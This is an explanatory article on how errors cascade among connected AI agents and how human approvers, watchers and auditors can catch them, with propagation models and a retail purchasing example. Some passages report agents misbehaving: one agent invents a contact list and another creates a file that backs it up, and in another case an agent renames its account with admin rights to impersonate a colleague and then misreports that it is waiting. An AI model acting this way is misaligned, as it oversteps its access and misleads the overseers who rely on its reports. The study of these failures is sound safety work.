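# Human oversight and auditing of interconnected AI agents to prevent cascading failures

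## What a cascading failure among AI agents is, and who watches for it

A cascading failure among AI agents happens when one agent's faulty output makes other agents fail in turn. It became a practical concern once companies began letting programs built on language models do work with real consequences, such as changing software, answering customers or ordering stock, and using one program's output as the next one's input. Human oversight of such a system means that the responsible people can see what the agents are doing, understand it and intervene. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, this is harder than supervising a single agent because there is more activity to look at and the explanation of any one result is scattered across several agents' records.

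### Agents, links and handoffs

An agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. This repetition distinguishes it from a program that sends a document through a language model once and stores the answer, or a fixed script that calls a model at set points. An agent that finds a supplier's price list missing can search for another copy, write to the supplier or work from last year's prices. Companies want agents for this flexibility, but it also makes their mistakes hard to list in advance.

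A link is any channel by which one agent affects another, such as a message, an order, or a file that both can open. A handoff is when one agent passes work or information to the next. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others know or do. This definition is deliberately wide, so the assistants of two employees who edit one spreadsheet form a multi-agent system even if nobody meant to connect them. Two copies of the same program count as two agents, since each works from its own context.

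Errors can start in the handoff between agents, even when both are working normally. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure city and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the usual choices for the company's travellers and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

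### Isolated errors, cascades and common causes

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish errors from failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this distinction to agents, in which an error is a deviation in the system's state and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. For example, a wrong number in a forecast is an error, and it may lead much later to a failure, such as paying for goods that nobody wants.

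Most errors do not spread. Suppose an agent that sorts incoming mail puts an invoice in the wrong customer's folder, and a clerk moves it before anyone uses the folder. This is an isolated error, and moving the invoice is the only repair needed.

A failure can cascade only if something links the agents. Reid and colleagues describe a clear case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a group chat and a file system. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, so the error could spread without any message between agents. The four agents searched for the list for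 four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

In a common-cause failure, several agents fail because they share a flaw or a dependency, and nothing passes between them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one underlying model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the bank takes their agreement as a sign of safety. From outside, this can look just like a cascade. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether correcting the first agent in time would have protected the others. In the AI Village, removing the invented list at the start would have spared the other three agents their search. At the bank, the other four agents would still have missed the fraud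 if one had been corrected.

The two can also occur together. An agent built on the same model as its neighbour is more likely to have the same weaknesses, and so less likely to detect a mistake in what the neighbour sends it.

Not every wrong message starts a cascade. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that an agent that receives misleading information may reject, revise or adopt it. Only adoption passes the error on unchanged. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues treated adoption as the typical response, arguing that a language model lacks the feel for context that leads a human colleague to question an odd figure. Measurements have been mixed. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) scored the unsupported and false claims in text as it moved along chains of three agents. The score fell from 0.422 at the first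 agent to 0.272 at the last, so the chain removed more error than it added, though factual consistency and quality fell slightly. By contrast, a study by Barrak, cited in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, examined a system with a planner, an executor and a critic and found that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier agents' errors. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure.

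The difference may come from the receiving agent's job. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, each agent refined the text before it, so it had some chance to remove a bad claim. An agent that orders stock has no such chance, because it is given a forecast and instructed to meet it.

An error that nobody catches tends to begin long before it becomes visible. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and located the point at which each run first went wrong. The median was 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of another 67% of the run later. A person who looks only at the end of a failed run is therefore usually looking far from where the error began. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation,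 and the sample leaves out runs in which an agent caught and corrected the mistake, so the study cannot show how often errors spread.

### Where the human overseer stands

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agents at work with the power to stop them, or audit the record afterwards. Practitioners often call the approver a "human in the loop" and the watcher a "human on the loop". One person may fill all three roles, but each role allows a very different response once an error has spread beyond its source.

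The approver has the most control over any single action, because the agent cannot send an order until the approver accepts it. But the approver can judge only what they are shown, and an order for ten times the normal quantity can look justified when it arrives with a matching forecast. Refusing the order also leaves the forecast in place, where other agents can still read it and act on it. To end the cascade, the approver has to ask where the forecast quantity came from, which is a different task from checking whether the order matches the plan.

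A watcher can stop only what has not happened yet, and cannot undo messages that other agents have already read or payments that have left the account. How much the watcher can save depends on how early they notice the failure and what they are allowed to do about it. Someone who has a dashboard but no power to intervene can only observe the failure. Reid and colleagues list the powers that matter: stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to tools, rolling back actions that are still waiting to run, and forcing a return to manual work.

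An auditor works too late to prevent the effects being examined, but has time to compare the records of several agents. The auditor can find the initial error, correct the stored figure that agents are still using, start a refund or cancellation, and change the system so that the same mistake does less harm next time. An audit can even catch a slow cascade before it ends. The search for the invented contact list lasted four days, so a daily check of the shared files could have cut it short.

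A run described by Wang and colleagues illustrates all three positions, though it involved a single agent among simulated colleagues. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions in the 22-minute run, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. An approver for outside changes would have had only those two to review, and could have prevented the lasting damage by refusing the renaming. A watcher could have ended the waiting at any moment, but the account would have kept its false name. An auditor could have restored the name and asked why an agent on this errand had administrator rights.

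Companies use all of these positions, though the evidence on how is thin. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. This was a cautious way to work, and some companies still seem to be cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents that allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Part of that fall may be due to differences in who answered the survey.

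Less is known about what reviewers do day to day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field made up largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies in which people check outputs in mostly artificial tasks. Research on how people oversee agents at work has only begun.

### How companies deployed agents in 2026

For their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. In the middle of that year, many organisations had several agents, but deliberate coordination between them was rare. Inside companies, agents mostly helped staff with code, research and scheduling, where a person or a test could check the result. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or using a handbook to answer questions. Some of these worked in stages,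 with one agent directing a query to a specialist agent. But the specialist usually received the whole original request and only one agent was active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

Coding tools were the main exception, since they already start worker agents that handle parts of a task in parallel. Nobody had designed the other links. Agents working for different employees interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and customers had begun to send their own agents to services built for human visitors. A company that runs an agent behind a web form may not realize that the visitor filling in the form is also an agent.

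Newer surveys suggest that more organisations are deliberately connecting agents, at least among large firms. In September 2026 the consultancy KPMG reported that 25% of the organisations in its quarterly US survey were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, up from 6% in each of the two previous quarters. The survey covers large companies, and its spring round questioned 204 leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that use of agents in general was also growing at large organisations. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

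The jump from 6% to 25% is somewhat suspect. "Developing" can mean a project with nothing yet in use, and part of the rise may come from a change in how KPMG groups the answers, since in the first quarter it listed a further 9% separately as "orchestrating" agents. Even so, an increase is plausible. Surveys of executives probably also miss accidental links, because managers can't report connections that nobody knows about.

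### A purchasing system with seven agents

For example, a retailer might connect its purchasing from end to end, which most have not done. It might run five agents, while its supplier and carrier run one each.

| Agent | Company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Retailer | Reads sales reports and predicts demand for each product |
| Planning | Retailer | Turns forecasts into stock targets and warehouse space |
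| Purchasing | Retailer | Orders goods to meet the stock targets |
| Sales | Supplier | Accepts orders, sets goods aside and sends invoices |
| Payments | Retailer | Compares invoices with orders and pays them |
| Booking | Carrier | Reserves trucks for the goods |
| Reporting | Retailer | Summarises all of this for the retailer's managers |

Each agent takes 40 consequential actions an hour, meaning actions that another agent, a person or an outside system will rely on. That makes 280 an hour for the whole system, or about one every 13 seconds. The retailer can stop 200 of them on its own authority. The supplier's and the carrier's agents take the other 80, and the retailer can only ask the owners of those agents to stop them.

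The initial error comes from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, where it occurs in a manufacturing company. The forecasting agent misreads the label "10.5K units" as "105K units" on a bar chart in a sales report, so it forecasts 105,000 units of one product instead of 10,500. The planning agent raises the stock target to match and reserves warehouse space for the extra 94,500. The purchasing agent sends the supplier a rush order for 105,000 units. The supplier's sales agent cannot see the retailer's actual sales. It has a valid order from a known customer, so it accepts, sets the goods aside and sends an invoice. The payments agent checks the invoice against the order, finds 105,000 units on both and pays. The carrier's booking agent reserves ten times the trucks that the product normally needs. Finally, the reporting agent gathers the forecast, order, invoice, payment and booking, which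 all agree, and sends the retailer's managers a summary in which demand has risen tenfold and supply has kept pace.

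## Estimating how far one agent's error will spread

Estimating how far an error will spread starts with mapping which agents can influence which others. The map shows where the error could go, and the likelihood of it getting there depends on how often each agent accepts a wrong input. Several research groups have combined the map and these acceptance rates in mathematical models, but their experiments seem to disagree. In some, every agent comes to accept a single false claim, while in others a chain of agents removes more error than it adds. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what the receiving agents could check.

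### Drawing the map

An auditor can start by listing the agents, including any that belong to suppliers, carriers or customers. The auditor then records everything each agent reads and draws an arrow to that agent from every other agent that can write or change the material. If two agents both read and edit a file, arrows run in both directions between them. This is safer than starting from who messages whom, because it includes shared files. A diagram of messages in the AI Village would have missed the empty file that kept four agents searching for days.

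Logs are a better guide than design documents to how far an error will spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output appears in the text the second works from. In MetaGPT, one of the systems they studied, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a reviewer take turns, but each role reads several of the earlier documents, not just the latest. The reviewer can therefore pick up the product manager's mistake from any of three places.

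The next step is to mark the loops, hubs and company borders on the map. A loop is a route from an agent back to itself, so an error can return to its source and be mistaken for new information. A hub is an agent with many more links than the rest. Company borders matter because agents from different companies can together produce failures that no single company's controls can address, as Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report.

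For the retailer, assuming that the supplier's sales agent is the one that asks the carrier for trucks, the map has eleven arrows:

| Agent | Reads the output of | Handoffs from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | No other agent (it reads sales reports) | 0 |
| Planning | Forecasting | 1 |
| Purchasing | Planning | 2 |
| Sales (supplier) | Purchasing | 3 |
| Payments | Purchasing, sales | 3 |
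| Booking (carrier) | Sales | 4 |
| Reporting | Forecasting, purchasing, sales, payments, booking | 1 |

A wrong forecast can reach all six other agents, even though only two arrows leave the forecasting agent, fewer than leave the purchasing agent or the supplier's sales agent. Ranking agents by counting their arrows would therefore be a mistake. Five of the eleven arrows cross a company border. The reporting agent is one handoff from the forecast, so a summary for the managers could contain the wrong number before the purchasing agent has ordered anything.

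This map has no loop, but someone could easily create one by accident, without changing either agent. If the reporting agent's summaries were saved in the folder where the forecasting agent looks for sales reports, the forecasting agent would use a summary showing a tenfold rise in demand as evidence for its next forecast.

### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues follow a single false claim through a group of agents that work in rounds. In the retailer's case the claim would be that customers want 105,000 units. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, and an agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count. The model uses three quantities:

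- *s* is the probability that a particular agent has adopted the claim.
- β (beta), the transmission probability, is the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim passes it to a particular reader in one round.
- δ (delta), the correction rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or consulting an outside source.

From one round to the next, each agent's probability changes as follows:

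new *s* = (1 − δ) × *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

The term (1 − δ) × *s* is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The term (1 − *s*) × *q* is the chance that it had not adopted the claim but does so now. Here *q* is the chance that at least one of the agents it reads passes the claim on:

*q* = 1 − (1 − β*s*₁) × (1 − β*s*₂) × …

with one bracket for each agent that it reads. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads one other agent that has certainly adopted the claim, *q* is 37%. With two such agents it is 60%, and with four it is 84%. So a claim that is not very convincing from any one source can still become hard to avoid once several agents repeat it.

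The formula assumes that each source has an independent chance of spreading the error, which is not true for every agent. The retailer's payments agent, for example, checks that the order and the invoice match. If both contain the same wrong quantity, they pass the check and the agent will almost certainly pay, so the formula underestimates the risk.

### When an error multiplies

While hardly any agent has adopted the claim, all the probabilities are small and *q* is close to β × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …). Each round then multiplies the overall level of adoption by roughly

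1 − δ + β × ρ

where ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the link matrix. The link matrix is the map written as a grid of numbers, with a one for every arrow and a zero everywhere else. Adoption grows if the multiplier is above 1, which means that βρ must be greater than δ.

Mathematicians define the spectral radius as the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. In plain words, it measures how quickly the number of possible routes through the map multiplies as the routes get longer. The retailer's own five agents can illustrate this in three different arrangements:

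- **Full mesh.** Every agent reads all the others. Any route can continue in four ways, so the number of routes grows fourfold with each step and the radius is 4.
- **Two-way star.** The planning agent exchanges messages with the other four, which have no links among themselves. A route can leave the planning agent in four ways but then has to come straight back. Two steps multiply the number of routes by 4, which works out at 2 per step, so the radius is 2.
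- **One-way chain.** Each agent reads only the one before it, from forecasting to planning, purchasing, payments and reporting. Every route ends after four steps at most, and the radius is 0.

A map without loops has a radius of 0, and a map with a loop has a radius of at least 1. The retailer's full map of seven agents has no loops, so its radius is 0. Saving the summaries in the sales-report folder would add only one arrow but raise the radius to about 1.5.

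*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses the spectral radius in much the same way for agents that repeatedly influence one another. Its matrix contains the strength of each agent's influence instead of ones and zeros, so errors fade if the radius is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The matrices in the paper's appendix match the three arrangements above: a star with two-way links, a complete mesh, and a one-way chain. The researchers planted a random codeword at one agent and counted another agent as having adopted it once the codeword appeared in its output.

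| Arrangement | Radius ρ | β | δ | βρ | Does the condition predict growth? | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | Yes | 100% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | Yes | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 92% |

The condition works for the star and the mesh but fails to flag the chain, where the codeword still reached nearly every agent. It tests whether an error can keep multiplying, which is impossible in a chain because the error passes through each agent and stops at the last one. An error can still do harm without multiplying. In a purchasing system, for example, a wrong order has to reach the payments agent only once.

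### Following the path in a one-way system

If a path has no loops, multiplying the transmission probabilities along it gives an estimate of how likely an error is to reach each agent. If every handoff in the retailer's five-agent chain has a 92% chance of passing on a wrong forecast, and each agent handles the forecast once, the probability of adopting the error is 92% for the planning agent, 85% for the purchasing agent, 78% for the payments agent and 72% for the reporting agent. On average, 3.3 of the four later agents would adopt it.

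*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), which models how one agent's preferences as an evaluator influence the next agent, also treats chains link by link. Influence dies out along a chain if every link passes on less than it receives. The model's spectral radius can't be used to detect this, because it is never below 1, even when influence is fading. Fading can also be too slow to help much in practice. At 0.92 per handoff, it takes more than eight handoffs to halve the chance that an error gets through, and few purchasing systems have that many.

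The multiplication assumes that the agents' responses are independent, but agents built on the same model may well accept the same mistakes. The value of 0.92 is only a rough guide. The experiment measured how readily agents copy a random codeword, which has no meaning, and they might treat an implausible forecast differently. The fitting procedure also started all five agents at the same average level of adoption, although the codeword started with only one. A company should use its own measurements where it can.

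### How much the growth condition can tell

For maps with loops, the condition is useful mainly as a reason to look for the loops. The fitted correction rates are so close to zero that nearly any loop satisfies the condition. In the star, δ is zero to three decimals, so any transmission satisfies it.

An error may not take over even when βρ is far above δ. Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of attacks in which they inserted a false claim into working systems. For CrewAI, a framework in which a manager agent directs the workers, β was 0.22 and δ was 0.02. With four agents in a star, the radius ρ is 1.73, so βρ is 0.38, or 19 times δ. Yet the claim ended up in the final product in only 42% of runs. The researchers describe their criterion as a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

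In small groups, chance strongly affects how far an error spreads. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven adopted a false claim. Their model uses the average number of agents to which each adopter initially passes the claim. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases and expect outbreaks to take off when it exceeds 1. In the simulations, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when the number was 0.64, in 19.6% when it was 1.2, and in 58.4% when it was 2.4. The risk therefore rises over a range around 1, and someone overseeing such a system should not treat a value just below 1 as safe.

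### Whether more links mean more spread

Niu and colleagues also tested real agents. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3, gave them invented tasks with two possible answers, and planted a false claim in one of them. The claim passed directly to an average of 0.67 other agents when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. A third of exposed neighbours adopted the claim in every arrangement, so it spread to more agents in the denser groups only because each agent had more neighbours.

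The effect on the final outcome was smaller. Niu and colleagues let 12 of the tasks continue until the claim stopped spreading. By then, 20% of the other agents had adopted it in the group where each agent had two neighbours, compared with 33% in both denser groups. This difference is uncertain because the numbers of tasks and agents were small.

Adding links increases spread if every link carries the claim at full strength. Niu and colleagues show mathematically that if each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, and all agents are equally susceptible, early growth does not depend on the number of links, because doubling the recipients halves the influence on each. This might describe an agent that can send only a few messages an hour, but not a shared forecast that five agents can each read in full.

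Removing links can also make agents less accurate, since they can use links to compare answers. Niu and colleagues give the example of 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. For a majority vote to be right 90% of the time, each agent has to hear from 16 others. If the agents accept false claims readily enough, 16 links each are enough for an error to multiply, so no arrangement can both prevent this and reach 90% accuracy. The calculation assumes that the agents' answers are independent. Agents that share a model gain less from voting, which weakens the case for adding links to improve accuracy.

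### Where the error starts

Xie and colleagues found the widest spread in experiments on six frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They gave the first agent instructions that included an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In LangChain, which runs its agents in sequence, an average of 89% had.

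The frameworks differed more in speed. In sequential systems, the notice spread one agent at a time. In systems with a central agent, adoption jumped as soon as that agent accepted the notice, and in LangGraph it was nearly complete by the second step. In group chats, adoption took at most three steps. Several systems had an agent assigned to review the work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

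Xie and colleagues then compared an error that started at the hub with one that started at a leaf, a worker agent linked only to the hub. The infection rate for the hub error was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI. For the leaf error, it was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The model correctly predicts that the hub is the worst place for an error, but it underestimates the gap. It ranks positions by weight, using the entries of the link matrix's principal eigenvector. In a star of four agents, the hub's weight is only 1.7 times that of a leaf, whereas the measured infection rates differed by factors of 6 and 10. This is probably because the model uses the same β for every link. In these frameworks, the hub sends instructions to the workers, and they send back reports, which the hub can ignore. An arrow that carries instructions is therefore more dangerous than one that carries reports,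 and the map should show the difference.

Hubs also matter in much larger groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 10,000 agents that choose between two words and do better when they match the agent they meet. Their choices followed response patterns taken from four language models. Once all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers permanently switched some of them to the other and looked for the smallest share that would convert the rest. In a network where a few agents, the hubs, have a great many links, the median share needed was 3% when the switched agents were hubs, 16% when they were chosen at random and 35% when they had the fewest links.

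The percentages from this game do not apply to a purchasing system, because neither word is an error and the agents gain by agreeing, but the ranking probably does. A shared product catalogue with a wrong entry is like an agent that never changes its word, because nothing the other agents tell one another will correct it. If every agent consults the catalogue, it is also a hub. Passaro and colleagues also found that, for most of the models, a population was easier to convert on a network than when every agent could meet every other. A test in which any agent can talk to any other may therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

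In a one-way system, the first agent usually has the most influence. Consistent with this, Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, found that a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure. A planner, an executor and a critic answered multiple-choice questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The executor and critic changed a correct answer to a wrong one in less than 2% of cases.

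### Why some groups of agents reduce errors

Xie and colleagues' result of 100% depends on how the error entered the system. They wrote it into an agent's instructions, which language models are trained to follow. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it hardly ever affected the final product. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the false claim affected the final product in 47% of runs.

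The results were very different when the researchers kept the same links between agents but presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix. The claim then reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32% to 52%. Giving the message more authority had a larger effect than most of the differences between arrangements of agents.

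Yu and colleagues found a similarly weak effect for an ordinary error at a single agent. They tested six ways of organising agents on questions that require facts from several documents. A false statement in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same statement in the material given to all agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Agents with a correct copy of the source can outvote or correct a neighbour that has a wrong one, but when every copy is wrong, no agent has the information needed to correct the error.

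The same explanation fits the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, in which the score for unsupported and false claims fell by about a third over three agents. Every agent received the original question along with the earlier answers. The questions covered familiar subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, so an agent could use what it had learned in training to improve on those answers.

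That fall probably overstates the benefit of passing work along. In the main experiment, the average scores for the models are identical to those for the positions, so GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA-3-70B may simply make fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order in a further experiment, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.42 when it went first, so reading two earlier answers did help it, but lowered its score by about 0.09 instead of the 0.15 in the main experiment.

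Some errors also survived in chains that were improving overall. Jamshidi and colleagues matched individual claims across each handoff. In 55% of cases the next agent corrected a false claim or made it less wrong. In 21% the false claim passed through unchanged, and in 7% it got worse. In 11% the agent deleted a claim, and in 4% it removed or distorted something that had been right, which helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly. A lower average score is less useful in a purchasing system than in an encyclopaedia article, because a single wrong quantity can cause all the damage.

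Barrak's results show when later agents correct an earlier one. The paper reports low repair rates, between 1% and 10%, but these appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that the planner got right. The accuracy figures are more encouraging. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o as planner gave wrong answers 40% of the time. The share of wrong final answers fell to 9% when Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the next two roles, and to 23% when two more copies of GPT-4o took them.

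Later agents made almost no improvement when the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went first. It was wrong 7% of the time as planner, and between 6% and 8% of the final answers were wrong, whichever models came after it. The tasks were multiple-choice, and the percentages are out of date because the models are from 2025, but the pattern is still plausible. Later agents could correct a wrong answer because they saw the whole question and could solve it again, and they helped most when they were better at it than the planner.

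Together these experiments suggest that an error is likely to spread when it arrives as an instruction or settled fact and the receiving agent has no other source to check it against. It is likely to fade when the receiving agent can see the original material, is competent to judge it, and is assigned to do so. These conditions matter more than the number of agents, so a long chain of competent reviewers with access to the source may be safer than a single handoff to an agent that can only follow instructions.

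The studies also used different measures, which makes their results look further apart than they are. Xie and colleagues' 100% is the share of agents that repeated or relied on one planted claim. Jamshidi and colleagues' score is an average over all the claims in a text, and Barrak counted wrong final answers. A chain of agents could lower the average number of false claims and still pass one particular claim to every agent.

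### Measuring each handoff

A company has to test its own agents to get usable probabilities. Yu and colleagues developed a method for doing this one agent at a time. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a language model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. From many pairs of runs, they estimated how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. They then combined these responses in the order the agents act to predict the change in the final output. An agent that acts three times appears three times in the calculation, so the method can handle a limited number of rounds in a loop without a spectral radius.

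The predictions ranked the conditions well. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread averaged 0.84 (1 would mean identical orders). A simpler method, which predicted the final change directly from the initial one, reached 0.47. The scoring was not entirely blind, because the language model had information about the planted error, though it was instructed to ignore it.

The method is less reliable for predicting the size of the effect. The rank correlations were above 0.8 for questions about both DNA and photosynthesis, but the average prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. So a company could use such a test to decide which handoffs need attention first, but should not rely on it to forecast losses. About 100 measurements per agent seem to be enough. In Yu and colleagues' tests, that many reduced the uncertainty to roughly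 a fifth of what it was with five measurements.

The retailer can make a rough estimate from the map and the experiments, even without measurements. The planning agent cannot see the bar chart, so it will probably accept 105,000 units, and none of the agents after it has another source for the demand figure. Each of these handoffs has a transmission probability close to 1, so the retailer should assume that a wrong forecast will reach all six other agents unless something stops it.

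Suppose the retailer lets the planning agent see two years of actual sales and tells it to question unusual forecasts. If it rejects half of the tenfold errors in tests, the chances of a wrong order, payment and truck booking each fall by half. This helps the reporting agent much less, because it reads the forecast directly. But when the planning agent rejects a forecast, the managers' summary will show a tenfold rise in demand next to an ordinary order, and a manager who notices the mismatch has a reason to ask where the forecast came from.

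## Failures with a shared cause, and the incidents on record

The map of links and the growth condition describe how an error travels between agents, so they don't cover cases where several agents make the same mistake independently. The retailer could have a second agent read every sales report, then compare the two agents' forecasts. But if both agents run on the same model, both may well read "10.5K" as "105K", and comparing their forecasts would not reveal the error. The map doesn't show this risk because it doesn't include which model each agent runs on.

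An auditor can fill this gap by listing, alongside the map, each agent's model and version, data sources, tools and instructions. Anything listed for two or more agents is a possible common cause. The list should also include shared files and memory, because agents that start with different information can adopt the same mistake by reading the same record or deferring to an apparent majority.

### Shared blind spots

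Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) applies the 60% figure to all 350 models, but it comes only from the 71-model leaderboard.

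Comparing the two models' answers would miss 60% of the cases where both are wrong, because their answers would match. In the other 40%, the answers would differ and someone could investigate. The 60% does not measure how often both models are wrong. Two models could each fail on 10% of questions, rarely the same ones, and still give matching answers in 60% of the few cases where both fail. The leaderboards also did not test whether one model notices mistakes in another's work, which a reviewing agent has to do.

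Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a developer raised two models' match rate by only 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for developer and, where they had the data, size and design.

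A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports an even higher figure, with models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average when they failed a question. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote rejects that answer when most of the models agree on a different one.

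### What a second checker adds

Suppose two agents check the retailer's orders and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 wrong orders, the first checker misses 100. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of wrong orders get past both. If it instead misses 50 of those 100, 5% get past both. Each checker has the same error rate in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

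Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. When both checkers miss the same share *p* of false claims, the share that both accept is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same claims. With *p* at 10%, the result is 1% plus *r* times 9%:

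| Correlation *r* | Wrong orders that slip past both checkers |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (average for models from different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (average for models from the same family) | 4.2% |
| 0.44 | 5.0% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% |

The two averages come from tests in which 15 downloadable models from five families judged whether claims were true. Gorbett and colleagues obtained them by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. A different type of classifier gave somewhat higher correlations, 0.35 and 0.42. The correlation for the models' written answers was about 0.25.

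By this arithmetic, choosing the second checker from another family lowers the share that gets through from 4.2% to 3.3%. In practice, even this small benefit depended on which classifier was used. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time with either classifier, while pairs from the same family did so 9.8% of the time with one classifier and 8.4% with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company learns much more by testing the pair it plans to use than by looking at who made the models.

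A more accurate second checker can help more than one less closely related to the first. If the second checker misses 5% instead of 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, the share that both miss falls to 2.9%. Adding many checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided about as much independent information as two.

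Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models both a claim and its opposite, such as one number being larger than another and the same number being smaller. The two claims can't both be true, so if both models accept both, they share an error. This check works only when the models contradict themselves. If both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset.

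Where possible, the second check should be of a different kind from the first. *Scaling Sameness* recommends using human review and fixed rules alongside language models, and suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unusual case as a possible warning. The retailer's order for 105,000 units would be stopped by a rule that holds any order for more than three times last year's sales, but a rule that compares the order with the forecast would let it through, because both contain the same wrong number.

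### When agents treat agreement as evidence

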